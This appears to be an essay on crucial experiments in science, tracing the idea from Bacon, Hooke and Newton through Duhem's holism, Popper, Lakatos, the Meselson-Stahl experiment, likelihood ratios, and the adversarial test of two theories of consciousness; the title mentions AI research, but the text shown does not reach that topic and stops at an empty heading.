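# The crucial experiment and hopes for decisive evidence in AI research

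## What did Bacon and Newton mean by a crucial experiment?

A crucial experiment is a test for which rival hypotheses predict different results, so that the result favours one over the others. In the simplest case, one hypothesis predicts that something will be observed and the other predicts that it will not. Much of the idea's appeal comes from a stronger version, the decisive experiment, whose result is enough by itself to establish one hypothesis or refute its rival. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over whether any experiment is decisive in that sense.

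The idea of a crucial experiment goes back to Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and statesman who wanted to rebuild the study of nature on organised observation. Robert Hooke named it in 1665, and Isaac Newton gave the most famous early example in 1672. The three men meant slightly different things by it.

### Bacon's signposts

In *The new Organon* (1620), Bacon catalogues the kinds of observation that deserve special attention. The fourteenth kind is "Instances of the Fingerpost", which he names after the signposts that stand where roads part. Sometimes an investigator finds two or more possible causes that usually occur along with an effect, and cannot tell from ordinary experience which one is responsible. A fingerpost is a case where one candidate still accompanies the effect while the other is separated from it. Bacon says that people sometimes find such cases by luck but mostly have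 to look for them.

Bacon's fullest example is the tides. The sea might move to and fro, like water in a shaken basin, or rise and sink in place, like boiling water. If it moves to and fro, the tide can come in on one shore only if it goes out on another. The Jesuit writer José de Acosta and others had reported that the tide comes in at the same time on the coast of Florida and on the facing coasts of Spain and Africa. Bacon sees that this doesn't rule out the to-and-fro explanation, because water could pour into the Atlantic from the Indian Ocean and raise both shores together, as a tidal river rises on both banks at once.

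In that case the ebb must be happening somewhere else, and only the Pacific is big enough. If Peru and the far side of China have their flood at the same hour as Florida and Spain, the water could not have come from another sea, and the to-and-fro explanation fails. Bacon suggests asking the inhabitants of Panama and Lima whether the tides on the two sides of the isthmus rise and fall at the same time.

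The comparison of Florida and Spain failed because the to-and-fro hypothesis does not, taken alone, predict opposite tides on those coasts. It does so only if no water enters the Atlantic from outside. A claim of this sort is an auxiliary assumption: a further claim, about instruments, conditions or background theory, that one needs in order to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. The Panama test has auxiliary assumptions too, and Bacon names one of them. The verdict is certain, he writes, "if we take it for granted that the earth is immovable". On a turning earth the water might fail to keep pace with the ground, pile up into a heap and then fall back. Bacon himself thought the earth stood still, but he counted the matter as open enough to propose another fingerpost for it a few paragraphs later. His test of the tides therefore leaned on the outcome of a test that nobody had yet made,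 and on an assumption that is false. (The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued nearly three centuries later that every experiment in physics leans on such assumptions.)

Panama would also have been a poor place for Bacon to ask his question. The tide rises by several metres on the Pacific side, but on the Caribbean side the change is often less than half a metre and may come only once a day, so the inhabitants could hardly have given him the yes or no he wanted.

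Bacon then supposes that the water does rise in place and asks what lifts it. He sees three possibilities: more water wells up from inside the earth, the water expands, or some "magnetic force" draws it from above. He argues that a magnetic force could not lift the whole sea at once, since nothing would fill the space underneath. It would have to heap the water up in the middle and drain it from the sides, so the middle of the sea would stand highest when the shores are at ebb. Sailors could check this in a strait with sounding lines. If the middle is not higher at ebb, the magnetic force must be "utterly rejected".

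Bacon's test would have led him to reject a nearly correct answer. Of his three candidates, the pull from above is easily the closest to the modern account, in which the Moon's gravity, with some help from the Sun's, raises the tides. The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side, and the difference drives water sideways across the oceans in very long waves, which the coastlines and the earth's rotation then steer. In an ordinary strait, the water in the middle drops at ebb along with the water at the edges, so the soundings would have come out against the pull. Bacon's mistake was in his picture of how a pull acts on water, an auxiliary assumption that he did not list.

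Bacon's two explanations of the tides also failed to exclude each other, because the Moon's pull makes the water travel, and the travelling water rises at the shore. Claudia Dumitru, whose analysis Walsh summarises, breaks a Baconian crucial instance into four steps: state what needs explaining, list the competing explanations, derive from one of them a consequence that the others rule out, and test it. This assumes that the list is complete. If the true explanation is missing from the list, or combines two items on it, ruling out one explanation does not establish the one that remains.

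Bacon did not treat all his fingerposts as final. One concerns whether a magnet itself gives a compass needle its northward direction or only prepares the iron for the earth to turn. Bacon proposed leaving a needle for six or seven days on a magnetic globe whose poles point east and west, then setting it on a pivot. If the needle turns north, the earth's presence "must be admitted as the cause". If it doesn't, that cause is merely "questionable", and the inquiry goes on. Jalobeanu (2014), in *Constructing Natural Historical Facts*, argues from examples like this that crucial instances sometimes settled a question for Bacon and sometimes only showed him where to look next.

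### From Hooke's mica to Newton's prisms

Hooke ran experiments for the Royal Society and read Bacon closely. In his *Micrographia* of 1665, he examined thin flakes of mica, which show vivid colours under a microscope. Lawson explains in *Hooke's Knowledge of Optics* that Hooke used this observation against René Descartes, who had attributed colours to the spin that particles of an invisible medium pick up as light refracts. The flakes produced colours without any great refraction and without a boundary between light and shadow, so neither could be necessary. Hooke called this an *experimentum crucis* and credited the phrase to Bacon, although Bacon had written of crucial "instances". Jalobeanu stresses that Hooke claimed little for the experiment. It ruled out one account of colour and gave some support to another, but he did not think it proved his own.

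Newton, then a young Cambridge professor known in London mainly for a small telescope, borrowed the phrase seven years later. In *A Letter of Mr. Isaac Newton* (1672), he describes how he let sunlight into a dark room through a quarter-inch hole, sent it through a glass prism and looked at the coloured image on a wall 22 feet away. He expected a round image because of the accepted law of refraction, which relates the bending of a ray to the angle at which it meets the glass, but the image was 13¼ inches long and 2⅝ inches broad. After allowing for the width of the hole, he calculated that the breadth corresponded to an angle of about 31 minutes of arc, the apparent width of the Sun, while the length corresponded to 2°49', more than five times as much.

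Before he came to his crucial experiment Newton went through the duller explanations:

- The thickness of the glass, the size of the hole, or the order of hole and prism might matter. He varied each of them and the image kept its shape.
- The glass might be uneven. He placed another prism the opposite way round behind the first, so that regular bending would cancel and irregular bending would get worse. The image came out round.
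- Rays from opposite edges of the Sun meet the prism at slightly different angles. Newton calculated that such rays should still leave the prism only about 31' apart. He then turned the prism by four or five degrees, a far bigger change of angle, and the colours hardly moved on the wall.
- The rays might curve after leaving the prism, as a tennis ball does when a slanting racket gives it spin. He could see no curve, and the image lengthened in proportion to its distance, as it would with straight rays.

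Then he took two boards, each with a small hole in it. He placed one close behind the prism and the other about 12 feet further on, with a second prism behind it. Light had to pass through both holes, so it always reached the second prism from nearly the same direction. Newton slowly turned the first prism to send each part of the coloured image in turn through the far hole, and watched where it landed on the wall. If bending depended only on the glass and the angle, every part should have landed in the same place. Instead, the light that the first prism bent most was also bent most by the second. Newton concluded that "Light consists of Rays differently refrangible", meaning that some rays bend more than others under identical conditions, and that this difference had stretched the image.

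The experiment is good evidence for that much about light that has left a prism. But Newton also held that colours are "Original and connate properties" of the rays, so that white sunlight contains all of them before it touches any glass. Both boards stood behind the first prism, so every ray he examined had already gone through it. The same patches would appear on the wall whether the prism separated colours already in the light or created them, provided that the created rays kept their character afterwards. Newton had a separate argument about white light, which was open to separate objections. He gathered the colours with a lens and found that they made white where they met, and that the white turned coloured again if he blocked one of them at the lens.

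### The objections

Hooke replied within days. In *Robert Hooke's Critique of Newton's Theory of Light and Colors*, he fully accepted the observations, having made hundreds of similar trials himself, but denied that they forced anyone to accept Newton's theory. Hooke thought white light was a simple pulse in a uniform medium. In his account, refraction sets the pulse askew, one side of the disturbed ray gives red and the other gives blue, and the remaining colours are dilutions and mixtures of the two. He saw no more need to suppose that the colours were already in the original light than that an organ's notes were in the air of its bellows before the air reached the pipes. He wrote that he would be glad to meet an *experimentum crucis* that could "divorce" him from his hypothesis, but that Newton's would not do it, since both hypotheses predicted what Newton saw. He added that he could produce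 two or three other hypotheses that also predicted it.

Newton, annoyed, replied that summer that he had rested his whole case on this experiment and that Hooke had rejected it without giving a reason, which was not quite fair to Hooke. He also had a better argument. If refraction splits each ray and spreads it out, a second prism set crosswise to the first should split the parts again and spread the image into a square. Newton had tried this, and the image stayed long and narrow and only tilted to 45 degrees. This result counts against any account on which refraction always splits rays. It counts less against the view that the first refraction changes the light and later ones preserve the change. Newton thought that view unintelligible, but he had not shown it to be false.

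Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, sensibly judged Newton right about white light only as far as how refraction separates it into colours and recombines them. Whether the colours are already there before the light is refracted proved harder to settle. Later in that century, physicists worked out that they could describe white light mathematically either as an irregular pulse or as a sum of regular waves of every colour.

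Newton's printed letter had no drawing of the two boards, and Ignace-Gaston Pardies, a Jesuit mathematician in Paris, suspected that turning the first prism altered the angle at which light met the second. If so, the ordinary law of refraction could explain the result. Newton went over the experiment again in detail and supplied a figure in *Letter, from Isaac Newton to Henry Oldenburg for Ignatius-Gaston Pardies*. The holes and the angle both stayed fixed. Pardies said he was satisfied.

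The English Jesuits at Liège were harder to satisfy. Lucas (1676), in *A Letter from Liege concerning Mr. Newton's Experiment of the colour'd Spectrum*, confirmed that on a clear day the image was longer than it was broad, but he never got a length more than three and a half times the breadth, whereas Newton had reported five. He also sent several experiments against Newton's theory. In one, he fixed silks of several colours along a brass ruler under water and looked at them from the side. He reasoned that if colours bend differently, the silks should appear out of line, but neither he nor people who did not know the purpose of the trial could see any crookedness. Newton, in *Mr. Newton's Answer to the precedent Letter*, treated the proportions of the image as a new question and pointed out that he had never prescribed the exact angle of the prism. He wanted Lucas to drop the many experiments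 and try the crucial one, arguing that experiments should be judged by weight rather than number. Lucas took up the crucial experiment in a letter of October 1676, and the quarrel continued.

Other people had trouble producing even the long spectrum. Fara (2015), in *Newton shows the light*, blames missing details, such as the kind of glass and the shape of the prisms. When rivals reported that they could split Newton's supposedly simple colours further, he told them they had the wrong sort of prism. He may well have been right, since bubbles and veins in the glass do spoil the effect. But he had no independent standard for a good prism, and as Fara notes, the right sort seemed to be whichever proved him right. The quality of the glass was an auxiliary assumption, and each side could adjust it to save its own view. A modern attempt at the experiment also failed at first. The University of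 Flensburg's *Newtonian Prisms* reports unexpected optical effects in the second spectrum, and the group had prisms of period quality made to find out why.

Neither Newton nor Lucas learned from their disagreement that different glasses spread the colours by different amounts, even when they bend light about equally. Lucas's prism had a slightly smaller angle than Newton's, 60° against 63°12', and bent light a little less. A calculation from the two men's own figures shows that this accounts for only part of the gap between their results. With Newton's spread of refraction, Lucas should still have seen an image more than four times as long as broad. The rest of the gap most likely came from a difference in the glass.

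That fact contradicts one of Newton's own inferences. He had calculated that a lens must blur each point of an object into a circle about a fiftieth as wide as the lens's opening, because it cannot bring all the colours to one focus. So he gave up on improving lenses and built telescopes with mirrors. Hooke protested that the difficulty was great but "not insuperable". Newton answered that he had meant telescopes of the ordinary construction, and that he had tried combining glasses with water. But *'A Less Agreeable Matter'* (Bechler, 1975) shows that in the *Opticks* of 1704 he relied on a rule by which any combination free of colour would also fail to focus. In 1758 a London optician paired two kinds of glass to make a lens that focused without the coloured blur. The rule was wrong because Newton had assumed that the difference in how much rays bend keeps a fixed relation to the bending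 in every material. The result of the crucial experiment, that rays do differ in how much they bend, still held.

It remains unclear what Newton meant his experiment to decide. His critics soon complained, Fara writes, that they could not tell which two hypotheses he was choosing between. He may not have been choosing between theories at all, but using the two boards and two prisms to show the unequal bending of rays so plainly that a reader could see the structure of the phenomenon. This reading fits the order of the letter, where the experiment comes after the ordinary explanations have failed and Newton has presented no full rival theory. It fits less well with the certainty he claimed. A passage cut before printing described his conclusions about colour as following from experiments "without any suspicion of doubt", and Jalobeanu thinks he gave Hooke's phrase a "dogmatic twist" that neither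 Hooke nor Bacon could have accepted. In the *Opticks*, Newton included the experiment as one of a long series and no longer called it crucial.

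## Can an experiment ever decide between two theories?

When Newton's rivals split colours that he held to be simple, he blamed their prisms, and the result alone could not show whether the prisms were at fault. Duhem thought that physicists can always defend a theory in this way. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he gives two arguments against crucial experiments, one about the theory that fails the test and one about the theory that passes it.

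The argument about failure starts from how physicists derive predictions. A hypothesis H about the nature of light implies nothing about where a spot will appear in an eyepiece until someone adds auxiliary assumptions, A. A failed test then looks like this:

- H and A together imply that O will happen.
- O does not happen.
- So H and A are not both true.

An experiment tests a hypothesis only together with its auxiliary assumptions, a point known as holism about testing. If the prediction fails, a physicist can blame the hypothesis, or keep it and blame something in the assumptions. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose from the symptoms of a whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and look at each wheel.

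Physicists of Duhem's time did defend a theory against a failed prediction by questioning another assumption. Otto Wiener tested Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim implied a pattern of light and dark bands, which did not appear. But Wiener had assumed that the brightness of light depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that if it depends on the potential energy instead, the result is consistent with Neumann's claim.

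### Light in air and water

Duhem's best-known example is a test that François Arago proposed in 1838. He said it would settle whether light consists of particles or of waves in an invisible medium, the ether. In 1850, Léon Foucault carried out the test, and Hippolyte Fizeau and Louis Breguet did so independently.

Both theories had to explain why light bends towards the perpendicular when it enters water. In Newton's theory, water attracts the particles of light as they reach the surface. The pull acts at right angles to the surface, so it speeds up a particle's motion into the water and leaves its motion along the surface unchanged. The particle's path gets steeper and its total speed rises. Newton's Dutch contemporary Christiaan Huygens supposed that light is a wave and travels more slowly in water. When a wavefront arrives at a slant, the edge that enters first slows down first, which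 turns the wavefront and makes its path steeper.

Both derivations lead to the same law of refraction, but with the ratio of speeds inverted. Water's refractive index, which measures how strongly it bends light, is about 4/3. Cassini (2015) calculates in *Una reivindicación de los experimentos cruciales* that light in water should therefore travel at 4/3 of its speed in air if Newton was right, and at 3/4 if Huygens was.

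Arago planned to compare the speed of light in air and water without measuring either speed. He would send one beam through air and another through water onto a rapidly spinning mirror. The mirror would have turned slightly further when the later beam arrived, so that beam would reflect at a different angle. Arago calculated that 28 metres of water and a mirror turning 1,000 times a second would shift the image by a sixtieth of a degree.

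Fizeau and Breguet improved on this by using paths of unequal length. They first made the water path 4/3 as long as the air path. Newton's theory predicted that the two beams would take the same time, while Huygens's predicted that the beam in water would take 16/9 as long. The deflection for water was nearly double that for air. Then they made the water path 3/4 as long as the air path, so that Huygens's theory predicted equal times, and they could see no difference at any speed of the mirror, which showed that light is slower in water.

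Duhem agreed that this showed something in Newton's optics to be false. He denied that it had to be the claim that light consists of particles, because that claim implies nothing about speeds without an account of how water acts on the particles. History supports him, since both the particle view and the wave view had been combined with both predictions. Morizot (2023), in *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique*, points out that Isaac Barrow, who held the Cambridge chair before Newton, had described light as particles that slow down in water. Hooke had described it as a vibration that speeds up.

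Newton's derivation also assumes that a light particle's mass stays the same when it enters water. Buenker (2003), in *Use of Hamilton's canonical equations to rectify Newton's corpuscular theory of light*, observes that the argument actually shows that the particle's momentum must be greater in water. This implies a greater speed only if the mass is constant, and a defender of the particle theory could have given up that assumption.

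Other attempts to rescue the particle theory fail. Alexander Wood suggested in 1927 that friction along the surface might slow the particles, but, as Morizot reports, A. I. Sabra showed that this yields the wrong law of refraction. Cassini suggests that gravity might become repulsive at very small distances. A repulsion at the water's surface would slow Newton's particles, but it would also bend them away from the perpendicular, whereas light entering water bends toward it. Duhem was confident that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had cared to. He was probably right, but the theory would have needed a new mechanics of light, which he did not supply.

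Foucault saw part of the problem. He wrote that if light had turned out to be faster in water, supporters of the wave theory could have saved it by changing their assumptions about the ether. Cassini takes this as a sign that Foucault already agreed with Duhem. But Foucault said this only about the wave theory, and he called his actual result completely decisive.

### The missing third theory

Duhem also argued that even if Foucault had refuted the particle hypothesis itself, and not just an auxiliary assumption, he would not have proved that light is a wave. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true, but two hypotheses in physics can both be false. A physicist can never be sure of having thought of all the possibilities.

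Duhem's example of a third possibility was James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light is a periodic electrical disturbance. Arago might have replied that this is still a wave. In 1905, a year before Duhem's book appeared, Albert Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets, which was harder to fit into Arago's two options. By the 1920s, experiments on the scattering of X-rays had persuaded most physicists that Einstein was right. In the modern theory, there is no ether, and light spreads out and interferes like a wave, but detectors register it one packet, or photon, at a time. Physicists still accept Foucault's finding, but neither of the theories it was meant to decide between. They now explain the lower speed by the way electrons in the water respond to the light.

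Something similar happened after Wiener's test. In Maxwell's theory, polarised light has an electric and a magnetic vibration at right angles to each other, one in the direction Neumann proposed and the other in his opponents'.

### Uranus, Mercury and good sense

If a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong, scientists need another way to decide which one to reject. Two problems in nineteenth-century astronomy show how hard that decision can be.

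Newton's laws alone do not imply where Uranus will be on a given night. Astronomers also have to assume how many planets there are, how heavy they are, and that no other forces matter. By the 1840s Uranus had clearly strayed from its calculated path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, dropped the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet, and calculated where another one would have to be. Observers found Neptune in September 1846, less than a degree from the predicted place, as Gillies (1995) recounts in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*.

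Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could confirm that it existed. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess motion at about 41 seconds of arc per century, less than an eightieth of a degree. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity, which gave an excess of about 43 seconds, within Newcomb's margin of error.

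No astronomer in 1860 could have told from the two discrepancies alone that a missing planet caused one and a wrong theory of gravity caused the other. Mercury's was so small that a minor correction must have seemed the sensible choice. Astronomers could distinguish the cases only by looking for the planets. Even when they failed to find Vulcan, other explanations were still available, and some astronomers preferred a cloud of dust near the Sun to giving up Newton's theory.

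Duhem thought that scientists use "good sense", a trained judgement, to decide when it is reasonable to repair a theory and when to replace it. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory of light with one correction after another, while Augustin Fresnel kept producing experiments that favoured waves. After Foucault's result, Biot gave up the particle theory. He could have kept defending it without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought he would have been "lacking in good sense".

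This is a fair description of how scientists behave, but it's not much help to anyone who has to choose between theories. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that vanity distorts it, and he judged relativity badly himself. Gillies notes that Duhem dismissed it as an aberration of the German mind in a wartime booklet of 1915, the year Einstein explained Mercury's orbit.

### Popper and Lakatos

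Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting its theories, thought that a crucial experiment could refute the losing theory but could not prove the winner, as the traditional idea held it could. He agreed that a test always bears on a theory together with background knowledge. Still, if two systems share every assumption but one, and a result contradicts one system and agrees with the other, he thought it reasonably safe to blame the assumption on which they differ.

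Cassini objects that the shared assumptions may be false. Suppose one theory predicts that a liquid will be at 20 degrees, its rival predicts 22, and both sides trust a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. If the liquid is at 20, the thermometer will show 22 and people will reject the true theory. The objection rules out certainty, but Popper asked only for reasonable safety, and people can check thermometers. The bigger problem in practice is that serious rivals seldom differ in just one assumption. Newton and Huygens disagreed about what light is, but also about the ether and how water acts on light.

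Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who worked with Popper in London, thought that scientists defend whole research programmes. Each programme has a core of central claims that its supporters keep, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion and gravity were the core and the list of planets belonged to the belt, so Le Verrier was revising the belt both when he proposed Neptune and when he proposed Vulcan. Unlike Duhem, Lakatos offered a standard for judging such revisions. A revision counts in a programme's favour if it predicts something new that observers then find, as they found Neptune. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if it only patched its failures.

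Lakatos concluded that people call an experiment crucial only in hindsight. Astronomers treated Mercury's odd motion as one puzzle among many for more than fifty years, and it became famous evidence against Newton only once Einstein had a better explanation. The history of light fits this less well. Arago announced that his test would be decisive, twelve years before anyone managed to perform it, and Cassini argues that scientists usually recognise crucial experiments at the time. Lakatos could reply that the particle programme was already in trouble by 1850. But he set no time limit for a degenerating programme to recover, so a supporter like Biot couldn't use his standard to decide when to give up.

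### The copying of DNA

Weber (2009), in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, thinks that Duhem asked too much. Duhem's arguments show that an experiment plus deductive logic cannot single out one hypothesis, but scientists also use inference to the best explanation: they accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain what they saw. Weber's example is the experiment on the copying of DNA that Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl did in 1957. Biologists were then considering three schemes:

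- **Semi-conservative** (James Watson and Francis Crick): the two strands separate and each serves as a template, so every new molecule has one old strand and one new one.
- **Conservative** (Gunther Stent): the original double molecule stays whole and the copy is entirely new.
- **Dispersive** (Max Delbrück): old and new pieces alternate along every molecule.

Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, which made their DNA heavy, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. They took samples as the bacteria multiplied, then spun the DNA for many hours in a dense salt solution, where it gathers in a band at the level that matches its density. After one generation they saw a band halfway between heavy and light. After two, they saw the halfway band and a light band. The conservative scheme implies separate heavy and light bands with nothing in between, while the dispersive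 scheme implies a single band that gets lighter with each generation.

A follower of Duhem could still save the conservative scheme. Meselson and Stahl had assumed that each band consisted of separate double-stranded molecules. If every old molecule had instead stuck end to end to a new one, the pair would also have had the halfway density. They could not rule this out in 1957. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the DNA into smaller pieces with sound and found that its density did not change. Even then, someone could have supposed that the joins were too strong for sound to break.

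Weber argues that the original experiment was nevertheless strong evidence. The semi-conservative scheme and the known workings of the apparatus explain the bands without further assumptions. The conservative scheme can explain them only if the molecules stick together, and it gives no reason why they would. The sticking would also have to be remarkably complete, since any old molecule left unattached would have shown up in a heavy band. Weber concludes that the evidence supports the semi-conservative scheme together with the assumption about single molecules.

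Duhem's worry about missing rivals applies here too, because the best available explanation may still be a bad one. Weber concedes that other schemes were conceivable, such as one in which the cell destroys the original and builds two new molecules. But he argues that chemistry limited the options, since any scheme had to preserve the order of the bases, the chemical units that carry the genetic information. Baetu (2017), in *On the Possibility of Crucial Experiments in Biology*, denies that the experiment was crucial, arguing that its results were fragile and that the schemes did not exclude one another. Weber makes a good case that the result strongly favoured one scheme. He doesn't show that it was enough by itself to decide between them, and he acknowledges that this kind of inference can go wrong.

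### How far a result should move the odds

In *Reinterpreting Crucial Experiments*, Cassini (2023) replies to Duhem that a crucial experiment need not be decisive. Duhem's arguments count against decisive experiments. If they also ruled out crucial ones, they would rule out learning from any experiment, because, Cassini argues, every experiment relies on background assumptions.

Probability theory gives a way to say how strongly a result favours one hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes's theorem then gives:

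posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before the experiment, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterwards.

Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. A result has probability 0.95 under one theory and 0.05 under the other, so the likelihood ratio is 19. Someone who began with even odds should now favour the first theory by 19 to 1. But suppose there is a 30% chance that an auxiliary assumption fails, and that the result is then a coin toss whichever theory is true. The probabilities become:

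- under the first theory, 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815
- under the second theory, 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185

The ratio falls to about 4.4 when the doubt about the assumption is included. A sceptic who began at 10 to 1 against the first theory should then still be more than 2 to 1 against it. If the assumption were certain, the same sceptic should favour the theory by almost 2 to 1.

A more precise measurement would hardly help. Even if the two theories made opposite predictions with certainty, the 30% doubt would keep the ratio below 6. Cutting the doubt to 5% with the current measurement would raise the ratio to nearly 13, so the effort is better spent on checking the assumption. Another option is a second experiment that relies on different assumptions, since repeating the same experiment may only reproduce the same mistake. If the two experiments fail independently and both favour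 the first theory, their ratios multiply, and two ratios of 4.4 give slightly more than 19.

The 30% does not come from the formula. Weber worries that if people may choose their own probabilities for the auxiliary assumptions, the same experiment will be conclusive for some and not for others. He suggests using the quality of the explanations to narrow the range of probabilities. That helps with DNA, where few people would think it likely that the molecules stuck together so tidily. It would have helped much less with Mercury, where an unseen planet was an excellent explanation but turned out to be wrong.

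The odds also compare only hypotheses that someone has thought of. In 1850, a physicist who knew of Fresnel's work and Foucault's result could reasonably have favored Huygens's waves over Newton's particles by thousands to one, even though both accounts of light were wrong.

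## Did the head-to-head test of two theories of consciousness settle anything?

If Duhem is right, the losing side of any experiment can blame an auxiliary assumption once the result is in. One remedy is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design a study together and agree beforehand on what each theory predicts. They can also preregister the study by publicly recording the predictions, methods and criteria for passing or failing before anyone analyses the data.

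The Cogitate Consortium, which began with a meeting in Seattle in 2018, tested two theories of consciousness against each other. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2025) reported the results of its first experiment.

### The two theories

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible causal power over itself. Roughly, the parts must affect one another so that the whole does something they would not do separately. A camera sensor has no such power because its millions of light detectors work independently, so cutting it in half would lose nothing. The theory's measure of integration is Φ (phi), which its supporters think is probably highest in the back of the cortex, where neurons form a dense grid of local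 connections.

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), whose chief defender is Stanislas Dehaene, starts from what the brain does with information. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long connections amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place these neurons throughout the cortex, but most densely in its prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal regions. They describe conscious information as information that has become available for report, reasoning and flexible control. The broadcast should begin with a sudden surge of activity, called "ignition".

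Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, and testing directly for a global workspace is also hard. The consortium therefore tested each theory's predictions about where and when consciousness occurs in the brain. It concentrated on the back of the cortex for IIT and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, for GNWT, because the predictions differed most there. This means the experiment tested what Lakatos called the protective belt, in this case each theory's account of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that if a prediction fails, a theorist can revise that account and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core.

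### The design

The consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people, using three methods with different weaknesses:

- **Functional MRI (fMRI), 120 people.** It tracks blood flow, so it locates activity well but responds slowly.
- **Magnetoencephalography (MEG), 102 people.** It picks up magnetic fields outside the head, so it is fast but less exact about location.
- **Electrodes inside the brain, 34 people.** These were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons. The recordings are fast and local, but only cover the places where doctors had put electrodes.

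Everyone did the same task, watching faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appear one at a time for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Each category had 20 examples, which could face left, right or forward. In each block of trials, participants looked for two rare targets, such as one particular face and one particular object. In that case, the other faces and objects belonged to categories that mattered for the task, while the letters and shapes did not. This helped the researchers separate the brain activity that goes with seeing an image from the activity that goes with having to do something about it.

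The images were sharp and appeared where people were looking, so nobody could blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had consciously seen the irrelevant images too.

Dehaene, representing GNWT, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch, representing IIT, helped write the predictions. Teams committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Boly was a partial exception, since the Cogitate Consortium lists her as a principal investigator at one of the electrode sites, though other people recorded the data there. For the fMRI and MEG data, the analysts tuned their methods on a third of the participants, registered those methods, and then applied them to the rest.

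### Where is the content?

The first prediction was about decoding what a person was seeing from their brain activity. The analysts trained a program to identify the kind of image from activity in one region, then tested it on new trials. GNWT predicts that conscious content can be decoded from the prefrontal cortex, while IIT predicts that decoding works best from the back of the cortex and that adding prefrontal activity does not help. A theory could pass only if its region carried information about both the category and the orientation of an image.

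Using electrode recordings from the back of the brain, the program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the image was on the screen. Using prefrontal recordings, it was about 70% accurate, but only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The program still worked when the analysts trained it on images that were irrelevant to the task and tested it on relevant ones, which suggests that the prefrontal activity didn't just reflect the task.

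The results for orientation were harder for GNWT to explain. Guessing among three orientations would be right 33% of the time. For faces, the program identified the orientation with about 95% accuracy from electrodes at the back of the brain but failed with electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, and fMRI showed the same contrast. MEG gave 35% accuracy in the prefrontal cortex, but this may have been signal leaking from further back. The electrode data favoured the absence of orientation information in the prefrontal cortex by likelihood ratios of between 5 and 9.

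In a lecture at the Collège de France, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) replies that these methods are too coarse to pick up such detail. He points to recordings from monkeys, in which groups of prefrontal neurons distinguish 10 to 15 pictures. This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on an equipment limit that both sides knew about when they agreed to the test.

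Adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back of the brain did not improve decoding. IIT predicted this result, but it is also consistent with GNWT, because a broadcast need not add information. IIT's supporters had also classed the whole decoding prediction as non-critical, since what an observer can decode from a brain region may differ from the information that exists for the system itself.

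### How does a percept last?

The second prediction was about the timing of brain activity. According to IIT, activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the experience. GNWT's supporters predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appears, a return to baseline, and another burst when a blank screen replaces the image.

Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 194 responded to the images, and activity in 25 tracked how long the image lasted. Twelve of those 25 did so for every kind of image, and the other 13 only for some categories, mostly faces. Of the 53 electrodes that preferred faces, most responded only briefly at the start, and 8 kept responding. Patterns across many electrodes carried information about an image's category for as long as it was shown, but information about the orientation of faces faded after half a second. IIT still passed,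 because the agreed rule required information about only one feature of the image to persist.

In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when an image appeared. None showed the predicted pattern of responses at both the start and the end. A less restrictive search found one electrode that responded at both points, but after 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted. The analysts found the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, so they could detect it where it existed. MEG did not clearly support either theory.

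### Which regions work together?

The third prediction was about synchrony between brain regions. IIT's supporters expected areas that specialise in faces or objects to stay synchronised with the earliest visual areas, in a fast rhythm called gamma, for as long as the image lasted. GNWT's supporters expected the specialised areas to synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex.

The preregistered measure was how constant the timing stayed between rhythms in two brain regions. The results supported neither theory. The regions synchronized only briefly and at low frequencies, mostly because both were reacting to the same image.

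The analysts then tried an exploratory measure of whether the strength of activity in two regions rose and fell together. In the electrode data, this measure linked the prefrontal cortex to both face and object areas at about the time GNWT predicted. It also linked object areas to early visual areas, but only briefly, which counts against IIT.

This result was better for GNWT, but it deserves less weight than a preregistered one, because researchers who can choose among several measures are more likely to find one that gives a positive result. The comparison was also lopsided, with 472 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex and only 12 in the early visual areas. Using fMRI, the analysts found that the face area was connected to both early visual areas and part of the prefrontal cortex, as both theories had predicted, but they found no such connections for objects.

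### How the two sides read the results

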